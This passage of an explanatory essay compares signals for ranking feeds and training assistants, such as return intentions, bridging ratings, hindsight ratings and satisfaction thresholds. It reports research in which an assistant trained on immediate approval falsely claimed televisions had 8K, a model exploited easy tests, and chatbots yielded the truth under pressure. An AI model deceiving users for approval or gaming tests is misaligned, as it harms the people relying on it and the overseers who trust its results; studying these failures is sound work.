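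Asking people whether they intend to return may predict returns well partly because their answers reflect facts about them that have nothing to do with the video. Someone who opens the app every morning will answer "very likely" after almost any video. The researchers controlled for 28 days of past behaviour, but people also know things about their plans that no record contains, such as a holiday that starts tomorrow.

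The live experiment fits this interpretation. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the answers. A video got a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 76 percent, and lost points in proportion to the shortfall if it was below 38 percent. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, or three extra sessions in every 10,000, and the low end of the plausible range was barely above zero. Complaints changed far more, with reported content falling by 1.36 percent and "not interested" responses by 2.6 percent. The model therefore seems to have been most useful for removing videos that people disliked.

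The researchers acknowledge that two weeks can't establish longer-term value to users. Another problem is that the question asks users to predict the company's business metric, so a person who watches too many videos and regrets it every night could honestly answer "very likely".

### Settings and reflections

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) describes users' own settings as the most robust guide to what they value over the long term. But few people use them, so an untouched setting is weak evidence of what someone wants. Meta found that 0.72 percent of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the option on themselves, but 35 percent left the counts hidden when that was the default.

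In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to get around this with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks people for their preferences while they scroll. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, Compass offers to create a preference to avoid them. When a user wants more of something, such as science facts, the extension searches for matching videos and plays and likes some of them in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm learns to recommend more. It can also put matching videos straight into the feed.

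Over ten days, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences. Videos matching the users' stated wishes made up 49.3 percent of the feed with Compass and 20.3 percent with the other version. The Compass group revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the other group made one revision in total.

The larger share of wanted videos is weak evidence of benefit, because it is close to what the researchers built Compass to produce. A better test is whether people thought their time was well spent. Compass users rated this higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did report significantly more control over their feeds. On average, the group also watched wanted videos for nearly 50% longer than unwanted ones, which suggests that their stated preferences were sincere. The trial had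 only 15 participants, recruited through personal connections, so it shows little more than that the method is workable.

### Approval from people who disagree

Counting approval can also favor something that a large group likes and everyone else dislikes. Bridging signals instead reward approval from people who would normally disagree, as *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains. X uses a bridging signal for Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. Put simply, X shows a note publicly only if people on both sides of politics rate it as helpful.

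The calculation separates a note's appeal to everyone from its appeal to one side:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's position × note's lean)

Without the first two terms, and with each rater's position set to +1 or −1, a partisan note with a general appeal of 0.1 and a lean of 0.4 gets 0.5 from one side and −0.3 from the other. A more even-handed note with a general appeal of 0.3 and a lean of 0.05 gets 0.35 and 0.25. If nine in ten raters are on the side that the partisan note favours, it averages 0.42 and the even-handed note averages 0.34. Ranking by general appeal puts the even-handed note first, because the number of supporters on one side no longer matters.

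In 2020 Facebook found that comments that politically mixed audiences approved of tended to be of much higher quality and attracted less bullying. Twitter's researchers found that notes chosen this way were rated more helpful and corrected more false beliefs. Both companies were studying their own products, but bridging has since had an unusually large outside trial.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. It randomly assigned 9,386 American users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which ran for up to six months around the 2024 election. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points,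 roughly as much as it has grown every two and a half years.

Users with altered feeds spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The researchers conclude that less divisive ranking needn't conflict with the platforms' business. Users with altered feeds also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their well-being didn't change. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen user with an altered feed would report a worse experience than one with a normal feed about 51 percent of the time.

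The trial provides limited evidence about bridging as a signal, for two reasons. First, only one of the five alternatives ranked posts by approval from both parties, as predicted by a language model, and its effect on hostility was not statistically significant. The alternatives that clearly reduced hostility added news from reliable sources, or promoted posts that a classifier rated as compassionate or thoughtful and demoted toxic ones. Second, the researchers tested ten main outcomes. If the alternatives had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still have been a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result. The reduction in hostility is more believable than that suggests, because the estimated effects of all five alternatives were in the same direction and an earlier experiment on X had found a similar effect.

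The trial involved too few users for anyone to write posts to suit the new rankings. The researchers expect that writers would become more constructive if the whole platform changed. Some might instead learn only to sound constructive, as publishers once learned to write headlines that got clicks.

### Rating an assistant after the result

Hinge asks users how their dates went after they have met. A chatbot developer could likewise ask users to rate advice once they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared training on ratings given before the user learns the result with training on ratings given after.

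Their main test used a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, which were hidden from the customer. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so someone who paid $500 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8. A large language model played both the customers and the judges, and the researchers trained smaller models as the assistant.

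When the assistant was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training, but the customers' scores fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. When the judges saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before rating the conversation, training raised both satisfaction and the customers' scores, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions had 8K.

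The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because the assistant's claims during the conversation can't change it. Suppose a false claim persuades someone to buy a product that they expect to be worth 1 but that is worth −1, while an honest answer leads to no purchase and a score of 0. An immediate rating rewards the false claim. If the simulation wrongly shows a good outcome 20 percent of the time, the false claim scores (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × −1) = −0.6 on average, so training discourages it. Training discourages the false claim as long as the simulation is right more than half the time.

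Satisfaction itself held up reasonably well when people were asked about it late enough. Liang and colleagues also found higher satisfaction and better outcomes in an online study with people. Although trained only on shopping, their assistant also did better on tests of truthfulness, whereas training on immediate ratings made it worse than the original model.

The customers in the training wanted something specific, and a table of features showed whether they had got it. Simulating the next ten years of someone's mortgage is much harder, and simulating a marriage is harder still. Later ratings also don't solve the problem of Bob, who has come to believe conspiracy theories and would still rate his assistant highly in hindsight.

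### Tests, experts and principles

Developers don't need to rely on opinions when the work can be checked automatically, since flattery doesn't make failing code pass its tests. Anyone with the tests can also repeat the check. The more thorough the tests are, the better this signal holds up under optimization. Wen and colleagues trained a model that learned to exploit two easy tests, but it improved when they rewarded correctness instead.

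Checking whether an answer is correct doesn't show whether it served the person's purpose, so such checks are enough for fewer tasks than the list of checkable tasks suggests. In the experiment with Turkish high-school students, a program could have marked every practice answer, and by that measure the plain chatbot was a success. The harm appeared only in an exam that the students took without the chatbot.

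Developers can have experts write a rubric for work that a program can't mark. An expert can notice a dangerous drug interaction that a patient would miss, but doesn't know when writing the rubric that a particular patient works night shifts. A model usually does the marking, sometimes as inconsistently as in the Anthropic researchers' test of disempowering answers. A rubric can also reward padding. If advice about headaches earns a point for each of ten warning signs, an answer that lists them all gets full marks, even if the one that applies to the person asking is hard to find. The evidence mostly concerns how well answers meet the criteria, so it's unclear whether higher scores lead to better results for users.

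Written principles are more general than rubrics. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses in training its Claude models. The constitution tells Claude to avoid flattery and to care about people's long-term interests as well as their immediate wishes. It also warns against encouraging people to use or rely on Claude more than is good for them, but treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

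That standard relies on users' considered judgement, and it describes their interests better than a thumbs-up does. But it states an aim without providing a way to measure it, so during training a person or model still has to decide what a particular user would endorse on reflection. Anthropic's study of conversations that users later regretted covered a week in December 2025, before the constitution came out, so it can't show whether publishing or adopting the document changed anything.

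In an August 2025 statement on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It said it also watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. The first aim would require OpenAI to measure outcomes, and the statement gave no results for it. The second is retention, which is as ambiguous for ChatGPT as it is for social media. Growth in daily users was among the company's internal goals that October.

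### Satisfaction as a warning light

A company can also keep collecting satisfaction ratings without training on them. Someone can then investigate low ratings, as happened at the paper company where one department rated the accounts system 18 points lower than another. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says Pinterest similarly uses surveys about inspiration and relevance to evaluate new models before launch and to diagnose problems. Pinterest has also published a guide to such signals and encouraged other companies to do the same, according to MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets As It Shifts Signals*.

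Complaints are an especially useful signal. Facebook added a model that predicted which posts people would dismiss by pressing an X in the corner. These predictions helped reduce the prevalence of viral inflammatory posts by 8 to 10 percent. "Worth your time" answers also improved by 3.3 percent, although Facebook had not trained the model to predict them. *USM* (2024) describes a related method that uses in-feed surveys to limit bad experiences, because ordinary ranking gives too much weight to positive reactions. However, organized groups can use dismissals and reports to try to suppress posts.

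Narrow survey questions are better at revealing harm than broad ones. Meta has asked people whether they experienced bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past week, and changes to ranking often affect the answers. Overall satisfaction rarely changes enough to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations, a company needs answers from about 6,300 people in each group, and for a change of 0.01 it needs about 157,000. A survey of overall satisfaction can therefore miss a small harm to everyone or a large harm to a few people.

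In the trial by Stray and colleagues, a survey of users' experiences gave a useful warning. Polarization had fallen, and without the survey the researchers would not have known that some of the new feeds were less pleasant to read. User ratings gave no such warning about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which did well in the A/B test. A company should therefore keep looking for problems even when ratings are high. Low ratings are a reason to investigate, but not to automatically fix whatever caused them, since people also mark down an assistant for correcting them.

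Satisfaction can have a larger role as a constraint. The company sets a minimum rating, then chooses the version that does best on something else from those that meet it. Approval above the minimum doesn't count in a version's favor, whereas in a weighted total, like the one Meta used when it trained on hearts, enough approval can make up for a model being less helpful.

Of Naveed and Fain's four chatbots, the objective version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and stuck to the truth 81.9 percent of the time under pressure, while the ordinary version averaged 4.41 and stuck to the truth 59.6 percent of the time. A company that maximized satisfaction would choose the ordinary version. If it instead maximized accuracy among chatbots that scored at least 3.5 for satisfaction, it would choose the objective version, but with a minimum of 4 it would choose the ordinary one again. The accuracy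 figures came from a simulated user, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the minimum has to be low enough for a candid assistant to meet.

The evidence for using satisfaction as a constraint is mostly indirect. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, which is a reason to stop rewarding approval at some point, but they don't show where a company should set the minimum satisfaction level. To find that level, the company would need to follow users long enough to see how they fared, and published tests of these signals rarely run that long.

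| Signal | Predicts a separate outcome? | Holds up when optimized? | Confirmed by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted engagement | Yes, retention | Raises use for years, often at the expense of quality | Yes, for time spent |
| Retention | Weak guide to how much users benefit | Companies can raise it; benefit to users unclear | Outside studies found habit and regret |
| Quality measures | Yes, long-term retention | Yes, for up to two years | Little; mostly company records |
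| Surveys about single posts | Mixed | Gains in company tests | Partly, when researchers re-ranked Twitter feeds by stated preference |
| Intention to return | Yes, next-day return | Tiny gain over 14 days | No |
| Bridging | Yes, quality of comments and notes | Unknown once writers adapt | Related rankings reduced hostility but not well-being problems |
| Prompted reflection | No clear gain in time well spent | Ten days only | Academic trial with 15 people |
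| Ratings after the outcome | Yes, value of purchases | Yes, in simulations | Academic study, no test in a deployed product |
| Checkable results | Yes, if the check covers what the user needs | Only if the tests are thorough | Yes, anyone with the tests can repeat them |
| Expert rubrics | Little evidence on users' outcomes | Open to padding | Little evidence on users' outcomes |
| Written principles | A stated aim, with no measure of its own | Not yet shown | Not yet shown |
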